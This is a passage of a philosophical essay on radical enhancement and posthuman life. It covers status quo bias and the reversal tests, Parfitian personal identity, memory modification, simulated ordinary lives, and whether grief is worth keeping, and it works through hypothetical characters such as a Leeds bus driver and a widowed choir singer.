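Someone could survive a change and lose most of her reasons for wanting to survive, so Agar's point does not depend on whether the enhanced woman would still be Teresa. *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, a paper comparing him with Cohen, reports that he distinguishes the metaphysical question of survival from an "evaluative approach", which concerns what makes continued existence meaningful or valuable.

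The first radically enhanced people might gain new reasons, as children do when they grow up, but they would have nobody who had already made the change and could still share their old pleasures. Children have adults who can still enjoy a toy train with them. Agar's argument gives existing people a good reason to go slowly and to keep some connection with their old lives. It is much weaker for a mind that is posthuman from the start, because it never had human attachments to lose.

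Bernard Williams, who argued that endless life would become boring, also defended loyalty to human beings. In *The Human Prejudice*, published in 2006 after his death, he responds to philosophers who compare a preference for humans over other creatures to racism. He argues that there is no cosmic point of view from which humans could turn out to be unimportant. In his view, people judge what matters from within human life, where "she is a human being" can be a good reason to help someone. He imagines wise and benevolent aliens who conclude, after careful study, that the universe would be better without us. A human asked to agree might sensibly ask whose side the questioner is on.

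This directly challenges anyone who would hand the future to more efficient minds because the total would be higher. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) consider a similar defence of human nature, on which people may resist radical departures from it because it is theirs, just as ordinary morality lets them favour their own families. The comparison with families only partly supports the familiar life, because parents who favour their daughter want her to flourish and don't usually want her to stay exactly as she is. Loyalty to human beings therefore counts strongly against replacing them but less against improving them.

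Religious writers can give a reason that does not depend on loyalty. *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 note on artificial and human intelligence, describes human intelligence as a gift from God, who made human beings in his image as a unity of body and soul. It holds that a person's worth does not depend on skills or achievements. It also regards science and technology as part of human cooperation with God in perfecting creation, so it does not treat every improvement as an insult to God.

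Cohen had a secular version of this idea. He thought that people should accept some things as given, and he described as ghastly a man who gradually replaces his own flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes. But without a giver, it is hard to explain which things people should accept as given. The religious reason is also more stable over time. If everyone had become posthuman a thousand years ago, Cohen's principle would favour keeping posthuman nature, while a believer might still think that people had lost something they were meant to have. However, only people who share the religious belief have grounds to accept this reason.

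### The reversal tests

All these arguments could be excuses for disliking change. People do favour what they already have. When researchers offered Californian electricity customers several combinations of price and reliability, 60.2% of those with reliable service preferred to keep it, and 5.7% chose a cheaper, less reliable service. Among customers who already had that less reliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it and 5.8% chose the reliable one. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, cite this study as evidence of status quo bias and propose two ways to detect the same bias in ethics.

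The reversal test applies to someone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, such as human intelligence. If she also denies that reducing it would be good, she must think that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. That would be a remarkable coincidence, since a quantity that can take many values usually has only a few such levels. She has to explain why people are at one of them. If she can't, she has reason to suspect that she prefers the present level only because she is used to it.

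Sometimes there is a good reason to keep a human trait as it is. Natural selection has probably made the human heart about the right size for the body. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit and would require new doors, clothes and cars. Bostrom and Ord also consider the risk of unexpected harm and the view that benefits matter morally only if they go to people who will exist anyway. They argue that none of these reasons justifies keeping human intelligence at its current level. The environment has changed too much since humans evolved for natural selection to guarantee that this level is best, and cleverer people might reduce other risks.

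The double reversal test takes such explanations into account from the start:

1. A poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Doctors can offset it exactly with a safe gene therapy that raises intelligence permanently. It seems clear that people should take the therapy.
2. Years later the poison starts to disappear. If people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than they have ever been.
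3. It would be absurd to put more poison in the water to prevent this.
4. But the result of doing nothing is the same as if people had taken the therapy when there had never been any poison. So there is a strong case for taking it without the poison too.

Bostrom and Ord's argument is very good when applied to intelligence. It is harder to use against the familiar life as a whole, because a way of life is not a quantity that someone can increase or decrease. Gaining a magnetic sense, for example, would not mean having more of something people already have, as gaining intelligence would. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the reversal test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, since a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. Both tests also concern only consequences, so they do not address the objection that engineers should not change people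 without permission.

Nebel instead replies that preferring the status quo is sometimes rational. He does not think that being the status quo is ever in itself a reason to prefer something. If a genie offered to switch Britain to driving on the right, without accidents or expense, tradition alone would be a poor reason to refuse. But if Cohen is right, people have reason to preserve valuable things, and this gives opponents of enhancement an answer to the reversal test. Either raising or lowering intelligence might damage something valuable that exists now, such as a culture's understanding of itself. Opponents need not claim that the present level would be best for a society starting from scratch.

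Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of greater intelligence might still outweigh the loss. He warns that people may use Cohen's principle to rationalise a bias they would have had anyway, and he thinks injustice and harm usually matter more than preserving what exists. The double reversal test supports his caution. By the time the poison disappears, people have lived for years in a culture suited to their present intelligence. Cohen's principle would give them a reason to keep that culture, but hardly anyone would think that reason strong enough to justify putting any poison back. A defender of the familiar life needs to name something more valuable than the current average of some ability. Particular friendships, places and communities are better candidates, and people can often keep those as they become more intelligent.

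### Mourning ordinary life

Some people already feel this loss. In *The Other Side of the Tidal Wave* (2023), the AI researcher Katja Grace says the prospect of superhuman AI distresses her even if it kills nobody. She expects it to end or badly disrupt much of what she likes about the world, such as writing, explaining things, taking pride in a skill, and friendships in which people can be useful to one another. She does not trust that the replacements will be good, or that anyone will be able to reverse the change.

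A handloom weaver could have written something similar during the industrial revolution, and most people now would not want to go back to the world he was losing. He might still have been right about what would disappear and how it would affect people like him. Grace's worry about irreversible change is also separate from her attachment to the present, because someone who cared nothing for existing things would still have reason to hesitate before making such a change.

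Jurkovic (2025), in *Mourning a life without AI*, is more hopeful but still mourns the life he would have had without AI. He looked at his only pair of winter boots and thought he would probably never buy another, because the world as we know it would probably not last more than a decade. He thinks artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, might cause human extinction, but on balance he expects it to improve life and perhaps to let people live out their fantasies.

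On Cohen's view, this combination is consistent, even though people do not usually mourn an improvement, because a better replacement does not cancel the loss of what it replaces. Nebel's example is the biblical story of Job, who loses his children and animals and later receives ten more children and twice as many animals. Job has reason to love his new children and also to wish that the first had lived. His regret does not show that he would be better off without the new children, just as Jurkovic's mourning does not show that people should refuse the new world. If they accept it, they still have reason to look for parts of the old one to keep, perhaps by giving anyone who wants an ordinary life a right to go on living it.

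## Memory, personal identity and forgetting

Suppose Teresa, the bus driver from Leeds, accepts the new world and flourishes in it for ten thousand years. The person who is very well off at the end may not be her. If it isn't, she never had a self-interested reason to agree. Bostrom's example of Joe Bloggs turning into Haydn raised this worry about a sudden change, but Teresa could change so slowly that she doesn't disappear on any particular day.

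The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) discusses why a person is justified in having a special concern for one particular future person. Parfit rejected the obvious answer, which is that she will be that person.

### Direct links and overlapping chains

Parfit distinguished two relations that usually occur together. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links between a person at one time and at another, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a trait. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. For example, Teresa may remember nothing of her fifth birthday, but she remembers being twenty, at twenty she remembered being ten, and at ten she remembered that birthday.

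Suppose 99.9% of Teresa's links survive each year. The share left after *t* years is 0.999ᵗ, which is about 90% after a century, 37% after 1,000 years and 0.005% after 10,000, when about 45 of an original million links would remain. Yet she loses only one link in a thousand each year, so the chain never breaks. Parfit counted connectedness as strong if at least half as many links hold over a day as normally do in an actual person's life, and Teresa passes that test every day.

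Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters in survival, because identity is all or nothing while connectedness comes in degrees. In *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973), he argued that weaker connectedness can also reduce what a person deserves for her past actions and how far her past commitments bind her. If he was right, Teresa after 10,000 years is the continuation of the bus driver she once was, but the bus driver has little of the ordinary reason to look forward to being her.

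These figures count all links equally, but some matter more than others. Teresa would hardly change if she forgot most of her lunches, but she would change a great deal if she stopped loving her children. *A Transformationist Account of Personal Continuity* (2014), a dissertation chapter, tries to improve on Parfit here by working out how much the different components of connectedness matter. People today also probably lose links much faster than 0.1% a year. At 1% a year, about 45% survive over eighty years, yet people still think an old woman's happiness benefits the girl she was. Teresa would be in a similar position after a thousand years at her slower rate.

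Parfit thought a person could reasonably care less about a distant future to which few links connected her. If Teresa weights each future year by the share of links that survive, an endless life of constant quality counts for

1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + … = 1,000 years.

If her life improves by more than about 0.1% a year, the sum instead grows without limit. This would favour the optimised life, but the method is doubtful because it counts a sufficiently wonderful life as an enormous benefit to Teresa even when only 45 of a million links remain. By the same reasoning, Bloggs could gain from becoming Haydn if they shared one trivial trait, such as liking soup. It seems better to require a minimum level of connectedness before a future good counts as hers, though nobody could say exactly what that level should be.

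Some philosophers reject the whole approach and hold that a person is a living human animal. On this view, Teresa survives any mental change that leaves the animal alive, and a perfect digital copy of her mind would be somebody else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* reports that this view has a growing number of adherents. It gives a firmer answer about whether Teresa survives, but she could still ask why she should want the survival of an animal that cared about nothing she cares about.

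### Gradual growth and sudden redesign

Engineers offer Teresa an operation that will leave her with 40% of her links, slightly more than she would have after 1,000 years of slow change. But 40% is below Parfit's threshold of half, so the operation breaks the chain of continuity. If continuity matters, she survives the thousand years but not the operation. If only the number of links matters, the operation is slightly better.

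The engineers could also remove 0.1% of the remaining links each night for 916 nights. About 40% of the links would again remain, and the chain would never break. If Teresa just goes to bed every night and gets up slightly different, it is hard to believe that the slower schedule turns something like death into something like growing up.

Most people probably value gradual change for how it happens. When Teresa takes up the cello at 150, she changes because she practises, makes friends in an orchestra and gets interested in what they like. Each change makes sense to her, and she can decide what to hold on to. A redesign could preserve some of this if she understood each alteration and lived with it for a while before choosing the next. It would then take at least decades, though for a different reason than keeping the chain intact.

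### What memory adds to survival

Teresa could survive and still lose most of what makes her life feel like hers. *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics, gives the example of a cheerful person with Alzheimer's disease, whom people hesitate to call happy because he is no longer altogether there as himself. More fundamentally, the report argues that memory lets a person know whose happiness it is.

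Memory also connects Teresa to other people. If a neighbour looked after her children while she was ill, she can be grateful only if she knows about it. If she has forgotten it, she can read about it in a diary and feel some gratitude, but she can't recall the neighbour standing at the door with a casserole. The Council argues that responsibility and forgiveness also depend on truthful memory, because people can't hold anyone to account, or forgive them, for something they have forgotten.

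None of this requires remembering everything. The Council mentions Shereshevskii, a real patient whose photographic memory kept him from forming normal relationships. The posthuman Teresa who remembers every rehearsal might also remember every wrong note as vividly as when she sang it. Erler (2010), in *Does Memory Modification Threaten Our Authenticity?*, imagines a journalist whose enhanced memory keeps replaying his minor failures until he loses his self-respect. Erler regards this as a side effect that better enhancers could avoid, and a mature technology would presumably avoid it.

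Memory matters in another way if the order of events affects how good a life is. In *Well-Being and Time*, the philosopher David Velleman (1991) compares a life that improves from a deprived childhood to a happy old age with one that declines from a blissful childhood into misery. If four stages of the first life score 2, 4, 6 and 8, and those of the second score 8, 6, 4 and 2, both lives total 20, but most people would say the improving life is better. Velleman infers that the value of a life is not the sum of how well it goes at each moment.

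Velleman argues that giving more weight to later years wouldn't repair the sum, because how good a life is depends on more than the pattern of scores. Suppose a politician struggles for years and then either wins high office or wins the lottery and retires. His well-being might rise by the same amount at the same age in both cases, but only winning office makes the struggle worthwhile. Likewise, ten bad years of marriage can end in divorce and a happy second marriage, or can become the foundation on which the same couple later build a happy life. For Velleman, later events can change what earlier ones mean and so redeem them, although they can't make the bad years less unpleasant.

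If Velleman is right, a designer can't necessarily compensate Teresa for a wrecked life story by making her happier afterwards. He makes a stronger claim about creatures that have no idea of their lives as wholes. He thinks a cow can be well or badly off at a moment, but its good moments don't add up to anything *for the cow* because it can't care about a sequence of moments. Hedonium would apparently be in the same position, so a billion years of it might contain an enormous amount of pleasure without amounting to a good life for anyone.

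However, the argument about cows implies that an hour of agony is no worse for a cow than a minute, which is very hard to believe. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that creatures who can care about their whole lives have something extra to gain or lose.

Some philosophers deny even that. A later chapter also called *Well-Being and Time* defends the view that a life's story counts only when it affects experience. Nautilus' *Don't Treat Your Life as a Project* argues that the lives of Iris Murdoch and Michel de Montaigne were good because they were full of things worth doing, with no story tying them together. It adds that seeing life as an arc makes it something a person can fail at. This is a fair warning against planning Teresa's next thousand years as a single story. But even a life without one can include efforts that succeed or fail, and Teresa needs memory to know which did.

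### Editing painful memories

Memory also keeps the worst events of a life painful. In the experiments that prompted much of the debate, Larry Cahill and his colleagues showed people slides with either a dull or a distressing story. People normally remember a distressing story better. Those who had taken propranolol, a drug that blocks stress hormones, found the distressing story as sad as other people did at the time, but two weeks later they remembered it no better than the dull one.

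Roger Pitman's team then gave the drug to emergency patients within six hours of a trauma, usually a car accident. After a month, these patients had fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than patients on a placebo. After three months, symptoms in the two groups were similar, although the treated patients reacted less strongly to reminders of the trauma. Researchers have since had trouble repeating such effects.

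The Council accepts that some memories crush people, and it mainly objects to wider use of memory-numbing drugs. A witness who numbs her memory of a murder may come to think that it wasn't so terrible. Survivors of atrocities carry memories that everyone else needs, though the Council says that nobody should force them to suffer for the public's benefit. A wrongdoer could dull his own guilt, or drug his victim into feeling less wronged. The Council also fears that people with only happy memories would be shallow, because they could avoid grief only by never loving anyone deeply.

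It also argues that patients must take propranolol before anyone can tell who will recover without help. This objection would no longer apply if doctors could edit memories years later, but a memory gains connections over time, so removing it late may mean removing much else with it.

Erler thinks the Council confuses two senses of identity when it warns that edited memories could undermine who we are. If Lady Macbeth forgets the murder she encouraged, she still exists, but her narrative identity changes, meaning the set of traits and experiences that make her the person she is. Such a change can be admirable, as when a corrupt man reforms. Her forgetting is wrong because it leaves her with a false belief about her past. If she only dulls the memory, the wrong is that she avoids guilt she has reason to feel.

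Erler's hardest case is Elisabeth, whose classmates bullied her at school and who reasonably refuses to forgive them without an apology. She then dulls the memories, forgives everyone and is happier. Although the case involves neither falsehood nor guilt, Erler calls her choice inauthentic because she gave up a reasonable response that was her own. He allows that her happiness might outweigh this. His argument resembles the bias towards existing valuable things that Cohen defends, applied to a person's character. It gives Elisabeth a reason to hesitate, but probably not a strong one.

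Lavazza (2015), in *Erasing traumatic memories*, notes that such objections assume a fairly stable core that a person can be true to, and that experiments in cognitive science cast doubt on this assumption. Erler's "true self" can change over time, which weakens the criticism but also makes it harder to explain why Elisabeth should not choose to change hers.

In *The normativity of memory modification*, Liao and Sandberg (2008) discuss truthfulness, appropriate moral reactions, self-knowledge, agency and moral obligations. They conclude that individuals may decide for themselves whether to modify a memory, provided that they do not harm others, or themselves in certain ways, and have no duty to keep the memory. In the Big Think interview *Erase Memories to Achieve Your Own “Eternal Sunshine”*, Liao gives wiping all one's memories as an obvious example of self-harm and living in falsehood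 as a subtler one.

The case for relieving severe trauma is strong. Kolber (2006), in *Therapeutic Forgetting*, points to victims of assault, war and disaster who might otherwise suffer for years. Someone who can't enter a car park without reliving an attack is not gaining self-knowledge from the experience, and dulling the fear while keeping the memory of the facts would meet most of the Council's objections. Leuenberger (2022), in *Memory Modification and Authenticity*, likewise worries most about erasing or editing memories of facts, especially facts that explain who a person has become. Erler softened his position in *Memory Erasure and the Objection from Truthfulness* (2022), where he largely accepts that other considerations can outweigh truthfulness and treats even non-medical erasure as often less than ideal but not forbidden.

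### Forgetting so that old pleasures feel new

Technology could also erase good memories. If endless life threatens to become boring, as Williams feared, Teresa might remove her memories of a favourite piece of music every twenty years, so that it would be new to her fifty times over a millennium.

Being able to experience a work afresh is a real gain. Many people envy a friend who has not yet read a novel they love, and nobody would think Teresa foolish for wanting to forget who committed the murder in a detective story. Memory of facts and events is partly separate from the memory behind abilities and habits, so she could in principle lose every recollection of Fauré's *Requiem* and be surprised to find that she can already sing the alto part. But if that skill makes the music sound familiar, she would have to lose some of it too for the piece to seem new.

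She also loses what she gained from hearing a piece many times. After twenty years she notices how the inner voices move, and remembers the performance at which her friend got the giggles. If she erases the music thoroughly, she may have to erase that evening too, and only her friend will remember it. If everyone in the choir erased different years, they would share fewer memories and jokes. Zawadzki (2022), in *The Ethics of Memory Modification*, warns against editing memories without considering the person's relationships.

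The losses grow quickly with the scale of forgetting. At the extreme, Teresa could live the same happy eighty years 125 times in ten thousand years, forgetting everything after each round. Almost no memories or intentions would connect one round with the next, so the second would benefit the present Teresa little more than a happy life for a very similar woman in Bradford would. This is true even though adding up the good moments would give 125 good lives' worth of happiness. No effort in one round could produce results in another. If the cycle were short enough, the result would be Karnofsky's nice moment repeated for ever.

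Teresa's prior consent mostly justifies erasing her memory of a novel or a symphony, especially if she keeps a note saying what she erased and why. With the note, she can stop, and she isn't deceived about her past. Without it, she can't withdraw her consent because she doesn't know she gave it. For a complete wipe, consent is weaker still on Parfit's view, since past commitments bind less as psychological connectedness falls. The more Teresa erases, the less authority her earlier self has over the woman who wakes up. She also can't consent for her children, who would have a mother with no memory of raising them.

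### An ordinary life in a simulation

Forgetting could instead make an ordinary life feel necessary again. Teresa enters a detailed simulation of pre-singularity Leeds and blocks her knowledge that it is a simulation. She drives a bus because she believes people need it to get to work. If games lose their point when a machine could win them instantly, forgetting is the most complete remedy, since she doesn't know that the machine exists.

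Very little about her needs to change. The engineers might remove one link in ten thousand and leave her character, her children and her choir as they were. The problem is therefore that she loses the truth about her situation, whereas with repeated lives the problem was survival.

Teresa loses less if her sister and friends have entered with the same block, since their quarrels are then as real as in any shared virtual world. Many of her everyday beliefs also remain true, such as that the bus is late or that her daughter is learning to drive. But if a friend in the simulation develops cancer, Teresa may sit beside her believing that nothing more can be done, when the people running the simulation could cure her in an afternoon. The fear and pain are real, but they seem unavoidable because of a false belief.

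Teresa may have reason to care about a difference she can't detect. People care about many things they may never detect, such as whether a partner is faithful or how their children will fare after they die. Before she enters the simulation, Teresa can care whether her future self will understand her own life. If she decides that she doesn't care much, she loses less by entering.

Teresa's consent gives outsiders a good reason not to stop her, if everyone else involved has also agreed. It does not show that the life is good for her, and she can't change her mind as long as the block works. One safeguard would be to wake her for an hour every year with all her memories, let her choose again, and erase her memory of the interruption if she goes back. She would then know both lives, as Mill required of anyone judging between them, and if she kept returning, her choice would be decent evidence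 that the life is good for her. An emergency exit for severe suffering would also help.

No such arrangement covers a child born inside. She didn't choose this life, just as a child of the winter community didn't choose hers, and she has no earlier life to wake up to. Her parents can't explain the situation because they don't know it themselves. It would be fairer to tell her when she grows up, but she would then have to keep it secret from her parents, friends and teachers, or they would find out as well.

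A faithful simulation of Leeds would also have funerals. Teresa might mourn a friend without being able to tell whether the friend had woken up outside the simulation or had agreed beforehand that her death in it would be real.

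## Grief in a life without unavoidable loss

Teresa can mourn her friend in the simulation only because she believes her friend is gone for good. Outside it, medicine might have made that kind of loss avoidable, and engineers might be able to remove the pain of any that remained. Most people would welcome an end to unavoidable death, but many would hesitate to give up grief as well, even though it is among the worst things ordinary people go through.

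### Why anyone would keep grief

Grief is a person's emotional response to losing someone or something that her life was bound up with, most often through a death. It usually includes sadness and longing, and often anger, guilt or relief too. Cholbi (2018), in *Regret, Resilience, and the Nature of Grief*, treats it as a process, citing Wittgenstein's observation that someone can feel intense pain for a moment, but it would be odd to say she felt intense grief for a moment. He also separates grief from mourning. A whole nation can mourn its dead soldiers, but only people who had built some of their own hopes around a particular soldier can grieve for him.

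Someone can defend grief without defending depression or prolonged grief disorder. Depression doesn't have to be about anything. Clinicians diagnose major depression when low mood or loss of interest lasts most of the day for at least two weeks, together with other symptoms. Grief tends to come in waves, often at reminders of the dead person, and usually leaves self-esteem intact. The American Psychiatric Association added prolonged grief disorder to its manual in 2022. The diagnosis applies to adults who, at least a year after a death, still long for the dead person or think about them nearly every day, and who have several other symptoms that disrupt their lives and go beyond what their culture expects.

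People who want to keep grief may believe that it is useful, that it is the fitting response to a loss, or that being liable to it is part of loving someone. Any of these beliefs could be true without the others. *The Rationality of Emotions Across Time* makes a similar point about emotions in general by separating three independent questions: what an emotion does for us, whether it fits the facts, and whether we have practical reasons to feel it.

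Grief seems useful. In *On Grief and Griefbots*, Voinea describes it as a kind of learning. A widow remembers the funeral, but her brain still expects her husband to be around, so she reaches for the phone to call him. Her habits take time to adjust to what she knows. However, mature technology could presumably update those habits without hurting her, just as it could protect her hand from a hot stove without pain. Once that is possible, only the claims about fittingness and love could justify keeping grief.

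### How quickly people recover

In a study published in 2002, the psychologist George Bonanno and his colleagues used interviews with older married Americans that began before any of them had lost a spouse, and followed 205 who were later widowed until eighteen months after the death. About 46% had few symptoms of depression at any point. About 11% became depressed and recovered within the eighteen months, while 16% became depressed and stayed so. Another 8% were depressed throughout, and 10% had been depressed during the marriage and improved after the death. The rest fitted none of these patterns.

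Without the earlier interviews, the researchers could have mistaken long-standing depression for grief. In *Love and Death*, Moller (2007) cites other studies with similar results. In one, nearly half of bereaved spouses never showed even mild depression. In another, bereaved spouses had more symptoms than a comparison group only at two months. Moller suspects that people exaggerate their grief in such surveys, because others like bereaved people better when they show more grief.

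The studies mostly measured depression, and some people with little distress still report grieving for a long time, so the results don't show that half of widows hardly care. Bonanno's participants were also mostly old, so we can learn little from the figures about a widow of thirty. The risk of death rises sharply after a spouse dies, but Moller notes that a husband's risk rises by a similar amount when his wife goes into hospital with a hip injury. The cause may therefore be the loss of practical help more than sorrow.

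Recovering quickly is also different from wanting to recover quickly. In a study published in 2017, Maya Tamir and colleagues asked 2,324 university students in eight countries how often they felt various emotions and how often they wanted to feel them. Students whose feelings were closer to the ones they wanted reported greater life satisfaction and fewer depressive symptoms, even when the emotions they wanted were unpleasant. About one in ten wanted to feel more of emotions such as anger and hatred. These results are at most weak evidence that a widow who wants to grieve is better off grieving, because the unpleasant emotions in the study were hostile ones and did not include sadness, and a correlation can't show that feeling what one wants causes well-being. Even if it does, engineers who could remove her grief could also remove her wish to grieve.

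### What a quick recovery might cost

Moller argues against what he calls the Adaptive Theory, the view that people should respond to a loss in whatever way leaves them best off. He rejects the obvious complaint that people who recover quickly from a spouse's death never cared. They may have been willing to die for their spouses, and people also recover quickly from other setbacks they plainly cared about, such as being denied tenure.

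He thinks two other complaints survive. One concerns importance. A baseball team that plays just as well after losing its star didn't need him as much as everyone thought, and a husband whose wife is happily remarried in two years may have been less important to her than he believed. The other concerns insight, and runs roughly like this:

1. People take in the value of things partly through their emotions.
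2. A few months after a death, most people's emotions no longer match the size of the loss.
3. So they no longer fully take in what they have lost.
4. Being out of touch with one's own condition is something to regret, even when it is pleasant.

To support the first premise, Moller points to patients with damaged emotions who struggle to make simple decisions because no outcome seems bad to them. He then imagines the Super-resilient, who would walk through fire for their spouses but, when a spouse drops dead, shrug and see what is on television. Most readers find them disturbing. The Sub-resilient are at the other extreme, and a death hurts them as much after fifty years as after half an hour. Moller argues only that people have some reason to regret recovering as fast as they do, even if recovery is best for them overall. He doesn't recommend becoming Sub-resilient.

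The philosophers Ryan and Erica Preston-Roedder disagree, in a reply that Danaher (2018) discusses in *Is it Too Soon?*, a post he wrote three weeks after his sister died. They distinguish being irreplaceable as a means to something, such as security or childcare, from being irreplaceable as a particular person. If a widow remarries and shares the mortgage and the cooking with her new husband, that doesn't show that she loved her first husband only for those things. He may also have shaped her values, which she keeps after the sadness goes.

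They also deny that sadness is the only way to stay close to the dead. A widow might continue her husband's unfinished projects, or dwell on happy memories that a more miserable person would avoid. This weakens Moller's inference that insight fades as distress does, because someone who laughs at her husband's old jokes is also recognising his value. But if she felt only gratitude for what she had, she would still be missing the part of her situation that it is gone.

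In a chapter also called *Love and Death*, Aaron Smuts argues that the prospect of recovering from grief dismays people mainly because they would stop caring for the person they love, and less because they would become blind to that person's past importance. This fits the guilt people feel at getting better, which is rarely about an error of judgement. Danaher felt this guilt himself but found it puzzling, because he believes that the dead no longer exist and so there is nobody left to abandon.

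### Self-knowledge and reasons that don't expire

Cholbi thinks Moller is right that grief can give people insight into their condition, but wrong to measure the insight by the pain. On his account, a grieving person attends to her relationship with the dead person, which can't continue as it was. Working out how it can continue makes her examine what she cares about. A doctor who chose medicine because her mother was a doctor may discover, after her mother dies, that she had wanted mainly to please her, or that she loves the work for itself. Recovering quickly is regrettable only if the grieving ends before she has learned anything like this. Cholbi finds no regular connection between how much people suffer and how much they learn, and someone who had an open, settled relationship with her mother might learn what she needs to with only modest distress.

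Cholbi's account of ordinary grief is better than Moller's because it explains why some people are stuck in misery and learn nothing from it. It gives less support to keeping grief in a future where people have alternatives. Cholbi says that divorce or estrangement can also lead to self-knowledge, and a patient friend or a very good therapist might help people gain it too. His argument is therefore mostly a version of the claim that grief is useful.

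In *Do Reasons Expire?*, Berislav Marušić raises a problem for the claim that grief is fitting. His mother died unexpectedly at 55, and he assumed that he would always be in pain over her death, but the pain soon passed. He asks how that could be all right, since the reason for his grief was her death and she is still dead. If grief was the right response in the first month, it is hard to see why it should be wrong, or even optional, in the tenth year.

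The puzzle matters much more in a very long life. Suppose a widow's grief starts at intensity *g* and halves every six months. However long she lives, her total grief never exceeds about 0.72 × *g* years, or about nine months at full strength. If the fitting response is grief that never fades, the total after *T* years is *g* × *T*, so a thousand years after the death she has had the full thousand years of grief. Anyone who wants to keep grief because it fits the facts must either explain why it may fade or accept that fitting grief would ruin an endless life.

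Cholbi's explanation is that the widow's situation does change, because she gradually settles how to relate to her dead husband. Na'aman, in *The Rationality of Emotional Change*, denies that an emotion must stay fitting as long as the facts behind it stay the same. He thinks philosophers have gone wrong by judging emotions one moment at a time. *The Rationality of Emotions Across Time* is more sceptical. It argues that emotions often fade in ways that make no sense as responses to the facts, so people do suffer from a kind of blindness, but that they have practical reasons to let the emotions fade and are free to act on those reasons.

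Marušić does not fully accept any of these solutions. In *The loss remains, so why does intense grief usually fade?*, he compares human beings to characters designed for a game. A sensible designer would make them capable of grief so that they could have friends, but would keep it short so that they could survive the next battle. Fading grief is therefore reasonable when seen from outside. But the grieving son is thinking about his mother, and remarks about his own resilience change the subject. Marušić calls the conflict between these two perspectives "double vision" and doubts that philosophy can cure it.

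Someone at technological maturity would really be in the designer's position, because she could set how long her own grief lasted. Marušić's account suggests that she could not settle this by thinking about the person she had lost. She would have to decide what sort of creature to be, a decision that humans are at least spared now because their grief fades on its own.

### Three offers to a widow

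Ruth, who sings next to Teresa in the choir, was married to Alan for thirty-one years. He died of heart disease eight months before doctors learned to reverse it.

A doctor first offers her a drug that ends grief and leaves her memories alone, so most of the objections to memory editing don't apply. If she takes it on the night Alan dies, she becomes one of the Super-resilient for as long as the drug lasts, able to recite what he meant to her but feeling nothing about it. If she takes it two years later, after she has sorted his clothes and worked out who she is without him, she loses much less. The case for the drug is strongest if she has developed prolonged grief disorder. Moller's argument has the uncomfortable implication that the widow who still can't get out of bed sees her loss most clearly. He can reply that seeing it clearly may not be worth the suffering, and in her case it surely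 isn't.

The next offer is Pearce's gradients of bliss. Suppose that an evening with Alan used to feel like +6 to Ruth, and her first evening without him like −8. After the redesign, the earlier formula *f*(*v*) = 15 + *v*/2 would make those evenings feel like +18 and +11. Without Alan, Ruth has less joy but no pain. She still prefers the world with him in it, would give up a great deal to have him back, and can still learn from his absence.

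Whether a feeling of +11 can be a fitting response to Alan's death depends on whether the zero point on the scale means anything. In *Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky (2009) points out that adding a trillion to every value in a utility function changes nothing, since the differences stay the same. If feelings work the same way, Ruth's drop from +18 reflects her loss accurately enough. But he adds that human brains have separate circuits for positive and negative feedback, which suggests that pleasure and pain differ in more than their position on a scale. Being even mildly pleased about a death seems to mean taking it for a good thing. Perhaps the designers could let Ruth enjoy her breakfast and the choir while her thoughts of Alan's death carried no pleasure at all. She would then feel something quite close to grief, but without the part that makes people want to escape it.

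Finally, a company offers Ruth a convincing copy of Alan. Much depends on what kind of copy it is. Today's "griefbots" are chatbots that imitate a dead person using their messages and recordings. Voinea worries that they could stop people from taking in that someone has died, since Ruth would know that Alan was dead and yet feel that he was answering her. But Voinea also thinks an occasional conversation might bring back the person Ruth was when she was with Alan, which photographs can't do, provided the software kept reminding her that it isn't conscious. Liu, in *Chinese philosophy's case against preserving the dead using AI*, draws on the Daoist text *Zhuangzi* to argue that such tools should help people stop needing them, and notes that this conflicts with business models that depend on keeping users engaged.

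A more advanced copy might look like Alan, hold Ruth's hand and feel real affection for her. It could do everything for her that Alan did, so he would be replaceable as a means. Danaher explains being loved for oneself as being loved for a whole, unique bundle of characteristics, but this doesn't quite exclude the copy, which might have the entire bundle. Ruth's reason to grieve must be that she loved a particular man, much as Cohen thought people should value a particular statue. Those who share Parfit's view of survival will say that a copy with enough of Alan's own memories and intentions, properly derived from his brain, gives her nearly everything that mattered in his survival. But nobody preserved Alan's brain, so engineers would have to build the copy from records and Ruth's memories, and it would be a new person who falsely believed that he was her husband.

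In *On Grief's Ethical Task*, Gormley (2023) reads C. S. Lewis's memoir of his wife's death as a struggle to see her independent reality, and he thinks that grieving well requires this. Real people keep correcting the picture others have of them. A copy built largely from Ruth's memories would agree with her picture of Alan, even where she was wrong. It might comfort her for years while making it harder to remember him as he was.

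### What would be left to grieve

A cure for ageing wouldn't help people who had already died. About 60 million people die each year, so if the cure came a week later, more than a million others would die before it arrived, as Alan did. They would also lose far more by dying than people do now. At seventy-four, Alan might have expected another ten years without the cure, but might have had a thousand with it. On Cholbi's distinction, Ruth's sorrow about those years is mourning for what Alan lost, and her grief concerns the marriage that she can't resume. She has reason for both, and will soon be surrounded by people with little experience of either.

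Death would not disappear either. If each person had only a one in 100,000 chance of a fatal accident each year, their chance of dying in one over 10,000 years would be about 9.5%, and someone with fifty close friends could expect to lose nearly five of them. Judging by Hornsey and colleagues' survey, others would choose to die, and their friends would have to say goodbye.

Relationships could also end without anyone dying. A husband who becomes posthuman may still be kind to his wife but have no interest in anything they used to do together. She could see him every day and still have lost the marriage as it was. This may be harder than bereavement in one way, because he could change back and doesn't want to.

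A former self is a stranger thing to grieve for. After a thousand years of gradual change, Ruth might read her old diary and miss the woman who wrote it, who was terrified of solos and trusted that Alan would always drive her home. She has lost a way of caring about things that she can't get back just by remembering it, even though nobody has died and she may prefer who she is now. People already feel a mild version of this about their childhoods, usually without wishing to be children again.

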